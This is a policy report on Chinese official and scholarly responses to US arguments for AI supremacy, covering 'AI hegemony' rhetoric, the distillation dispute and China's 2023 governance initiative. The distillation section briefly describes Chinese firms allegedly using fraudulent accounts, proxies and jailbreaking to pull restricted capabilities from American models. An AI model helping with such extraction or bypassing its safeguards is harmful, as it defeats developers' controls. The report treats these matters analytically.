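# How Chinese officials and scholars respond to Western calls for AI supremacy

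## What are Chinese officials and scholars responding to, and who speaks for China?

Since 2024 the US government and the heads of American AI companies have argued publicly that the United States and its allies must gain and keep a decisive lead over China in artificial intelligence (AI). Several of them want that lead to include military superiority. In this report, "superiority rhetoric" means any such argument. Chinese ministries, state newspapers, scholars and military writers have responded to it. They often accuse Washington of seeking "AI hegemony" (霸权, *baquan*), meaning that it uses its lead in chips, computing power and models to dominate other countries and block their development.

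The American authors disagree about what a lead in AI is for and how far it should go, which the slogans don't show. The Chinese replies come from people of very unequal standing, from Xi Jinping to engineers who post on social media, and a foreign newspaper may report any of them as the view of "China".

A few terms recur on both sides. Compute is the computing power supplied by the specialised chips used to train AI models. Companies train large models on thousands of these chips, and the American company Nvidia designs most of the best ones. Export controls are US rules that restrict the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington issued the first broad set in October 2022 and tightened it a year later. An open-weight model is one whose developer publishes its trained parameters, so that anyone can run or adapt it. Chinese laboratories have released many of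 the best-known ones. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Much of the American argument depends on forecasts that superintelligence, or something near it, will arrive within a few years.

### The American statements, 2024 to 2026

On 4 June 2024, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, released a book-length manuscript called *Situational Awareness*. He forecast that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do complex knowledge work at or above human level, could arrive by 2027. Lawfare noted that he was also raising millions of dollars for an investment fund based on that forecast.

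Aschenbrenner begins his chapter on China, *The Free World Must Prevail*, with the Gulf War. He writes that a lead of 20 to 30 years in military technology let an American-led coalition destroy the Iraqi army in 100 hours of ground fighting, with 292 coalition dead against 20,000 to 50,000 Iraqis. He argues that billions of automated researchers could compress a century of weapons development into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive as the coalition's lead over Iraq. He thinks the leading state could even locate a rival's submarines and mobile launchers and destroy its nuclear forces before the rival used them.

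Most of Aschenbrenner's proposals were domestic. He wanted American laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies, build their computing clusters in the United States, and work with the military and the intelligence agencies. He sought a lead of about two years, partly for safety, because a two-month lead would not give the United States time to stop for six months and check that it could control its systems. He called a safety treaty "fanciful" because either side could break it in secret and win. He proposed that Washington make China an offer only once American victory was clear. Washington would promise not to interfere in Chinese affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of AI, and Beijing would accept safety norms and limits on the spread of dangerous systems.

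Four months later, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, the leading AI laboratory that makes the Claude models, made a similar case. *Machines of Loving Grace* (Amodei, 2024), an essay mostly about medicine and poverty, proposed an "entente strategy", a phrase he credited to a forthcoming paper from RAND, an American policy research organisation. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply chain, scale up its AI quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would then "use AI to achieve robust military superiority (the stick)" and offer the benefits of AI (the carrot) to every country that backed its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would become isolated, until it was in their interest to "give up competing with democracies" and take the same bargain. Amodei hoped that this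 might produce an "eternal 1991", after the year in which the Soviet Union dissolved. He presented the plan as his current guess and acknowledged that the coalition's lead might be temporary.

The same essay's passage on politics inside autocracies probably matters as much to a Chinese official as the word "military". Amodei wrote that democracies with superior AI could win the "information war" and provide AI services that autocratic governments had no technical means to block. He imagined everyone carrying an AI version of Srđa Popović, the Serbian activist who helped to bring down Slobodan Milošević. Amodei's offer came with the hope that the other side's political system would not last, whereas Aschenbrenner, whose tone is far more warlike, had offered Beijing noninterference.

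Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns on AI risk, soon attacked the plan in *The AGI Entente Delusion*. He argued that it was against American security interests regardless of one's ethics. He also reported that while Amodei and RAND said "entente", others in the same circles privately said "hegemony" or "crush China". This is second-hand testimony from an opponent, so it is weak evidence of what the strategy's supporters intend. It does show that people on the American side of the argument also used the word "hegemony".

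In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to American ones at lower cost, and Nvidia's shares fell by about 17 per cent. Many people concluded that the export controls had failed. Amodei replied in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that they mattered more than ever. He argued that performance rises smoothly with spending. In his illustration, a model that costs $1 million to train might solve 20 per cent of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40 per cent and a $100 million model 60 per cent. Engineers keep finding ways to get the same result for less, but companies spend the savings on more capable models, so their demand for chips does not fall. Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. He wrote that the world would be "bipolar" if China could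 get millions of chips and "unipolar", at least for a time, if it could not, in which case the American side might gain a "commanding and long-lasting lead" in world affairs.

Amodei cited DeepSeek's reported stock of about 50,000 chips as evidence that the controls worked. The stock included Nvidia's H100, which the rules had always barred from China, the H800, which was legal until October 2023, and the H20, which was still legal and which he wanted banned. He argued that without effective controls, China would have bought only the best chips. In a footnote he added that the aim was not to deny China the benefits of AI in science and medicine: "The goal is to prevent them from gaining military dominance." Even if the footnote was sincere, it would not reassure Beijing, because the unipolar world that Amodei preferred leaves the chance of dominance with the United States.

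In March 2025, *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argued instead that no state could win such a race outright. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They were criticizing a proposal by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, for a "Manhattan Project" to build superintelligence. They reasoned that such a project would endanger every country if it lost control of its AI, and would leave every rival at its mercy if it kept control. Rivals would therefore sabotage it, starting with espionage and tampering with training runs, then moving to cyberattacks on power and cooling, and, as a last resort, missile strikes on datacenters. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers.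 Aschenbrenner had mentioned sabotage as a hazard on the way to victory, but Hendrycks and colleagues see it as the reason a bid for victory fails, since "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities". They still favored the West, and also wanted AI-enabled weapons, chip factories on American soil, and a Western world that "remains at the forefront".

On 23 July 2025, the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* under the heading "Winning the Race". Its introduction describes the United States as in "a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". According to the passage reproduced in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), a commentary by a Washington think tank, the country with the largest AI industry will set global standards for the technology and gain "broad economic and military benefits". President Trump's preamble, quoted in Computer Weekly, calls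 achieving "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" a national security imperative. The plan's three pillars are faster innovation, more infrastructure, and leadership in international diplomacy and security. China published its own action plan three days later.

Amodei's position hardened over the following months. On 26 January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) described as a 38-page sequel to his 2024 essay. He wrote that the United States should "absolutely not" sell chips, chipmaking tools or datacenters to the Chinese Communist Party, and compared such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. He argued that "at some level" the only answer to autocratic threats is "to match and outclass them militarily", and that a coalition that achieved predominance in AI could both defend itself and "contain" autocracies.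 He wanted democratic intelligence services to use AI to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside". He also described, without quite adopting, the view that powerful AI makes autocracy unacceptable anywhere.

These passages reflect a fear that, because each generation of AI can help design the next, whoever is ahead when that process becomes self-sustaining may be impossible to catch. Amodei doubted that nuclear weapons would still deter such a state. He applied part of the argument to his own side. His list of actors to worry about puts the Chinese Communist Party first and democracies second, and includes AI companies. He called domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda "bright red lines" for democratic governments, and asked for an international taboo on the worst uses of AI. Chinese critics who quote only the sentence about outclassing autocracies and admirers who quote only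 the red lines each leave out half of his argument.

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper published on 14 May 2026, describes two futures. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones; in the other, the two countries are nearly level. To reach the first, Anthropic asked Washington to close loopholes in the export controls, deter Chinese companies from distilling American models, and promote American AI abroad. One loophole is smuggling. Another is that the law covers the sale of chips but not remote access, so a Chinese company can train its models on American chips in a datacenter in Southeast Asia. To show the gap in hardware, Anthropic cited an estimate that Huawei would produce 4 per cent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. The company also objected to Chinese open-weight models because users can remove the developer's safeguards.

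Anthropic supports talks with Chinese experts on AI safety, but holds that they go best when the United States has "a large capabilities advantage". This assumption about bargaining is contestable, because a weaker party may have more reason to agree, or may refuse to sign anything that would fix its weakness in place. In *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, the newsletter ChinAI compared the company's writing on China to religious dogma, with its "infallible faith in a set of unquestioned beliefs". Amodei returned to the subject in a September 2026 essay.

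### A technical lead and military superiority

These texts differ in how far they call for military superiority. Aschenbrenner and Amodei's essays of 2024 and 2026 call for it explicitly. In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei argues for controls on chips on defensive grounds, to keep China from dominating militarily. Both the White House and Anthropic's paper of May 2026 call for a lead in technology and list military strength among its benefits. In Anthropic's favourable scenario, America's "overwhelming AI advantage is a powerful deterrent to aggression". Hendrycks and colleagues want strong armed forces but reject a monopoly.

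Not every wish for better models is a wish to defeat China, but Aschenbrenner and Anthropic make that distinction hard to maintain. Aschenbrenner derives the military advantage directly from the technical one. Anthropic writes that a regime with a new model could put its military capabilities into the field "in weeks, not years". If that is right, a Chinese planner cannot concede the technical lead and contest only the military one. Even a purely commercial lead therefore becomes more threatening to Beijing as it takes American forecasts about AI more seriously.

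The statements also differ in authority. Only the plan of July 2025 commits the US government. Aschenbrenner held no office and had a fund to promote. Amodei runs Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories and would gain commercially from tighter controls on them. That is a reason to check his factual claims, though it does not make his fears insincere. His essays were not covert government policy, since in January 2025 he was complaining that Washington still allowed sales of the H20. But Anthropic supplies AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so a foreign ministry would be careless to treat him as a private essayist.

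### Ranking the Chinese voices

The Chinese Communist Party controls the government, the armed forces and the main newspapers, and it censors everyone else. But censorship works mostly by removing what the Party will not tolerate, so a published opinion is not necessarily official policy. How official a text is depends on who approved it and whom it binds.

Xi Jinping's speeches and the central documents carry the most authority. The documents include the decisions of the Party's Central Committee, the five-year plans, and the plans of the State Council, China's cabinet. Ministries and provinces have to carry them out and report on their progress. In 2017, for example, the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and local governments wrote matching plans. The speeches and central documents are the best published evidence of Beijing's goals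 and priorities. But they rarely name a particular American essay, so readers can learn little from them about how the leadership judges one, and they contain nothing about secret programmes. The Party also often publishes a speech months after Xi gave it, so a passage that looks like a reply to Washington may be older than the statement it seems to answer.

Even documents with the highest authority are written for particular audiences. Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative to foreign leaders in October 2023, while the State Council writes its AI plans for Chinese officials. Where they differ, the State Council's plans are a better guide to what Beijing will fund, and the initiative is a better guide to what Chinese negotiators will say.

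The Foreign Ministry's spokespeople answer reporters on most working days from lines the ministry has cleared, so their words are reliable evidence of the official position but weak evidence of how concerned officials are. A spokesperson may condemn an American essay only because a journalist asked about it that afternoon, and may repeat a stock phrase about opposing "hegemony" only because the ministry had nothing new to say. A change in the stock phrase is more informative. The Commerce Ministry's statements deserve closer reading because that ministry runs China's export controls and can back its complaint with a legal measure.

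Texts in *Qiushi*, the Central Committee's journal of theory, vary widely in authority, depending mainly on who wrote them. A speech by Xi is a central document. An article by a minister shows how that ministry wants the Party to see its work. An article by a professor shows that the editors consider the argument sound doctrine and worth officials' attention, but no agency has to act on it. The same is largely true of the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, which publishes its more authoritative comments on foreign affairs under the pen name Zhong Sheng.

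Foreign reporters quote the *Global Times* too often. It is a nationalist tabloid in the *People's Daily* group, with an English edition for readers abroad, and its editorials often go further than the Foreign Ministry does. They show which arguments the propaganda authorities are content to see in circulation, but the presence or absence of an angry editorial does not show whether the government has made a decision or a concession.

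Some research institutes belong to the state. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations has ties to the Ministry of State Security, and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology works under the industry ministry. Their analysts write confidential reports for officials as well as public articles, so the articles give some idea of the options under discussion near the ministries, but not of which option officials chose. University scholars have more freedom and usually less access, though a few have both, such as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University, who chairs a national expert committee on AI governance. When scholars disagree in print, one can infer that the Party has not closed the question. One can infer less from their agreement, because no professor in Beijing could safely publish an essay in favour of American primacy. The same caution applies to writers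 in military journals and at military academies, who may be describing doctrine or arguing for a bigger budget.

Company staff have the least political authority but are among the most knowledgeable about the technology. An engineer at DeepSeek or Alibaba knows how many chips the company lacks but can't tell us what the Politburo thinks about superintelligence.

Anthropic overlooks this order in its May 2026 paper. On whether export controls work, it contrasts Chinese executives, who describe a shortage of chips as their chief constraint, with Chinese officials and state media, who call the controls futile and who, it says, are "likely angling to influence US policymakers". Preferring the executives is reasonable here, since they have direct knowledge. But they also have a motive, because they want to buy the chips; one of the people Anthropic quotes was playing down the worry that imports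 would slow China's drive for self-sufficiency. Elsewhere, Anthropic treats statements from Beijing as good evidence that China sees itself in a contest for technological advantage, without asking whom those statements were meant to influence. It also quotes only one cybersecurity analyst to show how Chinese observers saw its Mythos Preview model. The analyst wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had mounted a Gatling gun, but this is evidence only of what one analyst thought.

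## What do Chinese officials mean by "AI hegemony"?

When Chinese officials accuse Washington of "AI hegemony", they mean that it uses America's lead in AI to stop other countries from catching up. They rarely object in public to American companies having the strongest models and the most chips. Between April and September 2026, the Foreign Ministry and the Commerce Ministry made accusations of this kind four times, three of them in response to something US officials had just done or threatened to do.

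### The word *baquan*

*Baquan* (霸权) combines a character for power with *ba*, the old title of a lord who dominated other states by force. Confucian writers contrasted the *ba* with the true king, who won obedience through virtue. The word therefore implies disapproval that the English "hegemony" often does not, since Western scholars may use it neutrally for a leading position. It entered US-China diplomacy with the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the two governments agreed that neither should seek hegemony in the Asia-Pacific region, at a time when Beijing had the Soviet Union in mind. Chinese leaders have since promised repeatedly that China will never seek hegemony however strong it grows, a promise that makes sense only if hegemony is a kind of conduct that a powerful country can avoid.

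Xinhua, the state news agency, set out this usage at length in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023), which accused the United States of acting to "pursue, maintain and abuse hegemony" through interference, subversion and war. The Chinese title, given in Kekenet's bilingual text (2023), puts *baquan* beside *badao* (overbearing behaviour) and *baling* (bullying). Xinhua divided hegemony into political, military, economic, technological and cultural forms. AI was a small part of the argument then, one item in a list of technologies under American controls.

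Chinese diplomats had linked AI with hegemony before that report. The Foreign Ministry's *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (December 2021) said that countries must never use military AI "as a tool to start a war or pursue hegemony". It also asked major countries to "refrain from seeking absolute military advantage". Amodei's call for "robust military superiority" came almost three years later, so the Chinese position can't have begun as a reaction to him. In September 2024, Foreign Minister Wang Yi told a United Nations (UN) meeting that AI should not become a tool for maintaining hegemony, according to Xinhua's *AI should not be used to maintain hegemony* (2024).

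Such language was nonetheless rare at the UN, where Chinese diplomats addressed many developing countries and most often discussed AI in connection with development. In *Framing AI at the UN*, Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło (2026) sorted passages from 794 speeches that Chinese diplomats gave there in 2024 and 2025 by theme, and counted how often AI shared a passage with another theme. Of 412 such pairings, 165 were with development, 121 with governance and 7 with hegemony or the West. Including references to the United States raised the last figure to 8. The paper gives two different totals for the hegemony theme as a whole (196 and 232 passages), and its method could miss veiled criticism, but neither problem is likely to account for so large a difference.

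The earliest official text to use "AI hegemony" as an accusation appears to be the Commerce Ministry's statement of 27 July 2026, though a spokesperson may well have used the phrase before. The statement, *商务部新闻发言人就美宣称拟对中国人工智能企业开展调查并实施制裁答记者问* (2026), uses the words 典型的人工智能霸权主义行径. The ending *zhuyi* turns "hegemony" into "hegemonism", and *xingjing* is a disapproving word for behaviour. The ministry's English version, *MOFCOM Spokesperson's Remarks on the U.S. Announcement of Plans to Investigate*, translates the phrase as "a typical form of AI hegemonism". Xinhua's English service used "a typical form of AI hegemony" in *China urges U.S. to stop threatening sanctions against Chinese AI firms* (2026). The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University translated it as "a classic case of hegemonic behavior in the AI sphere", which is clumsy but keeps the stress on behaviour.

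### What the accusation contains

The Commerce Ministry gave its fullest version of this complaint on 9 September 2026, in a reply that the financial news site Wallstreetcn reprinted under the headline *商务部：美方AI蒸馏指控是推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断，中方坚决反对* (2026). The spokesperson accused Washington of protecting a monopoly over computing power and data, and of turning AI resources that everyone should be able to obtain openly and fairly into the exclusive property of a few companies. The spokesperson added that only the United States could win under this policy, but did not say what share of the world's computing power amounts to a monopoly or which data the Americans monopolize. Computing power is the more concrete half of the complaint, because a company without enough advanced chips can't train the largest models, however good its engineers are.

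The September reply does not mention the export controls on chips, but Xinhua had covered them in *US Hegemony and Its Perils* (2023). The technology chapter in China Daily's edition describes American limits on exports to China, pressure on the Netherlands and Japan to restrict chips and chipmaking equipment, and sanctions lists naming more than 1,000 Chinese companies. As a precedent, Xinhua wrote that Washington forced Japan into a semiconductor agreement in the 1980s and that Japanese companies' share of the world market fell from 50 per cent to 10 per cent. This account omits the South Korean competitors who took much of that market, but a Chinese official could easily find it instructive because Japan was an American ally with the same political system.

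Chinese officials and state media also object to technology alliances. Xinhua complained that Washington was using a "chips alliance" and a "clean network" to put labels such as "democracy" on technology and shut others out. Fu Cong, China's ambassador to the UN, told the Security Council in December 2024 that China opposed "small circles" aimed at particular countries, in a speech that Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło quote. China's delegation made a similar complaint in 2025 to the executive council of the OPCW, the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons, saying that a few countries must not monopolise the development and governance of AI. Amodei's entente strategy is close to what these diplomats describe, though Xinhua's report predates his essay by 20 months.

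The newest part of the charge concerns the American security services. In September the Commerce Ministry accused Washington of tying the interests of "individual companies and capital" to national security, and of using powerful state agencies to interfere in ordinary business. It also said that some American AI companies abused their market position by writing broad geographical restrictions into their user agreements. It suspected the security agencies of using their authority to support these restrictions. The ministry called them *bawang tiaokuan*, "overlord clauses", an everyday Chinese term for unfair small print that shares the *ba* of *baquan*, "hegemony".

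### The statements of 2026

On 23 April 2026 Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, signed a memorandum saying that foreign entities, mostly in China, were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems", according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The day before, the House Foreign Affairs Committee had advanced a bill to identify the companies responsible and authorise sanctions against them.

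A Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about the accusation on 24 April. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called it groundless and a deliberate attack on the progress of China's AI industry. Xinhua's *China urges US to stop technological coercion* (2026) uses the word "coercion" for what Guo opposed, but the ministry's official transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on April 24, 2026* (2026), does not. In the transcript, he urges Washington to "stop its containment on China's sci-tech development". Neither translation supports much interpretation. His answer was three sentences long and did not include the word "hegemony".

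Mao Ning, another Foreign Ministry spokesperson, was milder on 5 June. The state broadcaster CCTV asked her about Western media comment that the AI race had become a contest between China and the United States and might divide the world into technological blocs. According to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on June 5, 2026* (2026), she replied that AI must not end up "owned by major countries", and that rivalry had even less place in it. Xinhua published two English versions, and the second, *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026), replaced "owned by" with "the exclusive domain of". Mao also listed China's own proposals, including the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026) presented her remarks as a response to Western "hype". But Mao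 accused nobody by name, and taken literally, her sentence also applies to China, which considers itself a major country.

The tone changed in July, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on the 16th. Moonshot said the model performed at a world-class level on several benchmarks. DW's *美国警告制裁中国AI公司 北京反控美企蒸馏模型并威胁反制* (2026) reported that a senior White House official accused Moonshot of secretly copying an advanced Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. Reuters' *China accuses US of 'AI hegemonism', threatens countermeasures over potential probes* (2026) reported that senior US officials also said Chinese AI companies could face investigations, sanctions and trade restrictions.

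The Commerce Ministry used the phrase about AI hegemonism in its answer on 27 July. It responded to the accusation of copying by pointing out that Chinese companies had released their models very soon after the American ones, and that some Chinese models already led in certain capabilities, such as coding the visible part of a website. The first point presumably means that the companies had no time to copy. This is a weak argument, because a company can distil an older version of a rival's model, or keep distilling while it trains its own. A lead in one skill also does not show where a model's other skills came from. The ministry made a stronger argument when it cited American opposition to sanctions, including from nearly 200 start-ups that had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models. It promised "all necessary measures" against any action that substantively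 harmed China's interests.

Then, on 8 September, the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) issued a joint advisory. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), the agencies said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the fragments of words that language models process) from American models since 2024. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this. CyberScoop quotes them as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' strategy.

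The Commerce Ministry replied the next day, calling the advisory further proof that Washington was pursuing technological hegemony and a monopoly of computing power. It also made a more specific threat than in July, saying China would "resolutely" take countermeasures if the United States acted to contain Chinese AI companies in the name of fighting distillation. The website of the Party journal *Qiushi* carried a news agency report of the reply, *商务部：中方反对美方在人工智能领域推行科技霸权、搞算力垄断* (Yin, 2026). This gave the reply a wider audience among officials but no extra authority.

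The ministry did not say what the countermeasures would be or whom they would target, but it had shown in June that it could carry out such a threat. After Washington added Chinese companies to its list of "Chinese military companies", Beijing put 10 American entities on an export restriction list and took measures against 46 American companies in government procurement (*MOFCOM Regular Press Conference June 25, 2026*, 2026). In the September reply, the spokesperson also noted that the two presidents had agreed to government talks on AI, and said that China was willing to hold "constructive and professional" discussions on an equal footing. The threat and the offer of talks were both addressed to Washington, and the threat was conditional on sanctions for distillation that Washington had not yet imposed.

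None of the four statements names an American executive or an essay. Three responded to acts of the US government (Kratsios's memorandum, the July threats and the September advisory), and only Mao's responded to commentary. The pattern predates 2026. Global Times' *China opposes drawing lines along ideological differences* (2025) reported that the Foreign Ministry replied to a speech by Vice President JD Vance in February 2025. The ministry has also responded to Amodei, but the hegemony charge developed mainly in disputes with the US government. American laboratories were involved in those disputes because they were the first to complain of distillation.

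### The distillation dispute

To distil a rival's model, a company sends it a very large number of prompts and records the answers. Developers routinely do this with their own models to get a small, cheap version of a large one. The three American agencies accept that the technique is legitimate but object to Chinese companies using it to extract capabilities that American developers restrict, according to Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*.

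The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which in February 2026 accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of conducting 16 million exchanges with Claude through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts (Defense One, 2026). The average was fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which would make each account hard to tell from a busy customer's. That month OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek was still trying to distil American models by "new, obfuscated methods". Kratsios wrote of tens of thousands of proxies, and of jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into ignoring its restrictions.

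The American case for treating distillation as more than a breach of contract depends on where the capabilities go afterwards. Just Security argues that they lose their safety restrictions and reach the Chinese armed forces and intelligence services through "military-civil fusion", Beijing's policy of sharing technology between civilian companies and the military. The September advisory made a similar claim about military power and cyberattacks, as Chen and Li (2026) acknowledge in their *Global Times* article, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. The route is plausible because Chinese technology companies have many ties with the state. But Just Security, which supports sanctions, gives no example of a Chinese weapon or intelligence system that depends on distilled American capabilities.

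It also acknowledges that, before the September advisory, the debate over distillation rested on disclosures by the targeted laboratories, and the public record did not show how central distillation was to any one Chinese company. Those laboratories compete with the companies they accuse. The agencies can collect intelligence that private companies cannot, so their judgement that distillation is "the core" of Chinese strategy deserves some weight, although Chen and Li object that the agencies published no evidence for their accusations. Washington also has reason to settle on one account of how dangerous distillation is. In April Kratsios argued that distilled models' abilities might not hold up over time, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026), but in September the agencies warned that distillation was helping Chinese models narrow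 the gap.

Beijing answers that Washington applies double standards. The Commerce Ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that companies everywhere use, and said that American companies had distilled Chinese models on a large scale. In their note to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question about the United States* (2026), Georgetown's translators pointed out that the ministry was both rejecting the accusation and defending the practice. The two positions are compatible on a close reading of the Chinese. In September the ministry denied "industrial-scale" distillation, but it did not deny that Chinese companies had ever trained on the answers of American models. Neither statement mentioned fraudulent accounts. The closest the ministry came was its complaint about "overlord clauses", since a company would need false accounts to get around a geographical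 ban.

The comparison with American companies is weaker than the ministry suggests. The ministry named no American company in either statement. Even if its claim is correct, the models are largely open-weight, which means Chinese developers publish them for others to use and adapt. A company that downloads such a model and follows the licence has the developer's permission, unlike one that registers thousands of false accounts. The ministry did not make a stronger argument, that American laboratories had trained their own models on books and websites without the owners' permission.

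### Does the charge hold?

The claim of a monopoly fits chips much better than it fits models. The estimate that Anthropic cited puts Huawei far behind Nvidia, and American controls help keep the gap wide. But China's own Commerce Ministry says that some Chinese models are ahead. Chen and Li report that on OpenRouter, a service through which developers reach many companies' models, Chinese models had been used more than American ones for 19 weeks in a row, and four of the five most used were Chinese. OpenRouter's customers are only part of the market, but Chinese companies would not lead there if an American monopoly had shut them out.

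American officials have made it easier for Beijing to question their motives. The White House put "global dominance" in the introduction to its AI plan. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this". Chen and Li took the remark from the American outlet Breitbart and set it beside the advisory. These statements do not prove that the security concerns are a pretext, because an official can sincerely fear Chinese cyberattacks and also want American companies to keep their lead. But they make it hard for Washington to tell Beijing that it does not want to hold China back.

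The accusation that security agencies work for particular companies is the least convincing part. The FBI investigates trade secret theft in many industries, and an advisory on how companies can protect themselves penalizes no one. American business is also divided. Start-ups that want Chinese models would lose from sanctions, and cloud companies have worried about the cost of complying with the House bill, so it is too simple to say that the state is serving American capital. The accusation would become stronger if Washington restricted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and cited distillation as the justification.

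American critics can reply that Beijing is condemning an ambition it shares, as the State Council's goal for 2030 shows. The Chinese answer, which follows from the meaning of *baquan*, is that a country may want to be first, but using its lead to keep others down is hegemony. The distinction is reasonable, and it covers the American export controls, whose purpose is to deny China the best chips. But it has to apply to China as well. In October 2025 the Commerce Ministry announced controls on rare earths, metals needed for chipmaking equipment, that would have required some foreign companies to get a Chinese licence before selling to each other. It suspended them a month later as part of a trade truce. Chinese officials described those rules as a lawful defence of national security, and American officials describe their own controls the same way.

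## What do China's 2023 initiative and 2025 action plan propose instead?

As an alternative to what it calls hegemony, Beijing proposes that every government may develop AI, whatever its political system, and that no group of countries may keep the means from the others. Xi Jinping put this forward in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 ("the Initiative"). The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 ("the 2025 Action Plan") added a list of projects. The Initiative has more proposals about controlling AI than about access to it, whereas most of the 2025 Action Plan is about building and using AI. Neither text is binding. In 2026 China founded an international organisation by treaty, but it was still not operating in November.

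### The Initiative of October 2023

Xi announced the Initiative on 18 October 2023 at the third Belt and Road Forum, a meeting in Beijing of countries in China's overseas infrastructure programme. The English text, *Global AI Governance Initiative* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023), has three introductory paragraphs and eleven proposals.

China proposes that countries should have equal rights to develop and use AI "regardless of their size, strength, or social system". Of its proposals, this one bears most directly on American policy. Chinese diplomats use "social system" to refer to the difference between communist-ruled countries and capitalist democracies, so under this proposal a government's politics could not justify keeping AI from it. Amodei's entente strategy has the opposite premise, since he would offer the benefits of AI to countries that backed a plan for promoting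 democracy.

An equal right to develop AI does not by itself oblige anyone to sell chips. The same proposal addresses this by opposing "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to obstruct other countries, and disrupting the AI supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". "Unilateral coercive measures" is the usual Chinese term for sanctions and export controls that a country imposes without UN approval. It applies equally to the American chip rules and to China's rare earth controls of October 2025.

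The 2023 Initiative allows no exceptions to the right to develop AI, even for AI so dangerous that governments might want to forgo it. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gives its members a right to peaceful nuclear technology, but it also requires those without nuclear weapons to accept inspections. The Initiative grants a similar right without imposing a comparable duty.

Another proposal, on sovereignty, is that anyone who supplies AI products to another country should "strictly abide by" its laws, and that nobody should use AI to manipulate public opinion or to intervene in other countries' "internal affairs, social systems and social order". Chinese law includes censorship, so a foreign chatbot offered in China would break it by discussing the Tiananmen Square killings freely. The proposal would also rule out the "information war" that Amodei, a year later, hoped democracies would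 win.

On military AI, China asked only for a "prudent and responsible attitude", especially from major countries. This is milder than its Foreign Ministry's 2021 request that those countries not seek absolute military advantage.

The safety proposal is for "a testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". A program that runs a power grid, for example, would be tested much more strictly than one that sorts email. The European Union was negotiating a similar law at the time. Under the proposal, developers should also make their systems easier to explain and predict, and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The drafters did not define the risk levels or "human control", name anyone to carry out the tests, or explain what should happen to a system that failed. Shorter proposals cover privacy, discrimination, ethical review and the use of AI tools to help govern AI.

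The final proposal gives the United Nations a cautious role. Beijing supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" about an international institution to govern AI, which is a weaker commitment than supporting the institution itself. Countries would make decisions gradually and by consensus, with "full respect for differences in policies and practices". Requiring consensus keeps large states from dictating to small ones, but it also lets any government, including China's, block rules it dislikes.

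In *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China*, China's ambassador to the UN, Zhang (2023), asked the Secretary-General to circulate the text, and the UN did so on 30 October. Zhang listed it under five General Assembly agenda items, including sustainable development, cybercrime and the treaty against biological weapons. Circulation gave the text a UN document reference number, but the Assembly did not adopt it.

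### What was the Initiative answering?

Xi announced the 2023 initiative on 18 October, the day after the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls on AI chips and two weeks before the British government opened an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The initiative was not a response to Amodei's essay, which appeared in October 2024.

The new chip rules announced on 17 October almost certainly did not prompt the Initiative, because a foreign ministry does not draft and clear eleven proposals overnight. But the Initiative's clause on supply chains fits the first broad controls well, and those were already a year old, so the new rules made an existing complaint more timely.

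The Bletchley summit probably had more to do with the timing. Britain had announced it in June 2023, and the Initiative gave Chinese officials a published position to take to a meeting whose agenda others had written. The attack on "exclusive groups" fits the G7 better than Bletchley, though. The G7, a group of rich democracies, had begun work on common AI principles that May without China. Britain invited China to Bletchley, and China and the United States both signed the summit's voluntary declaration.

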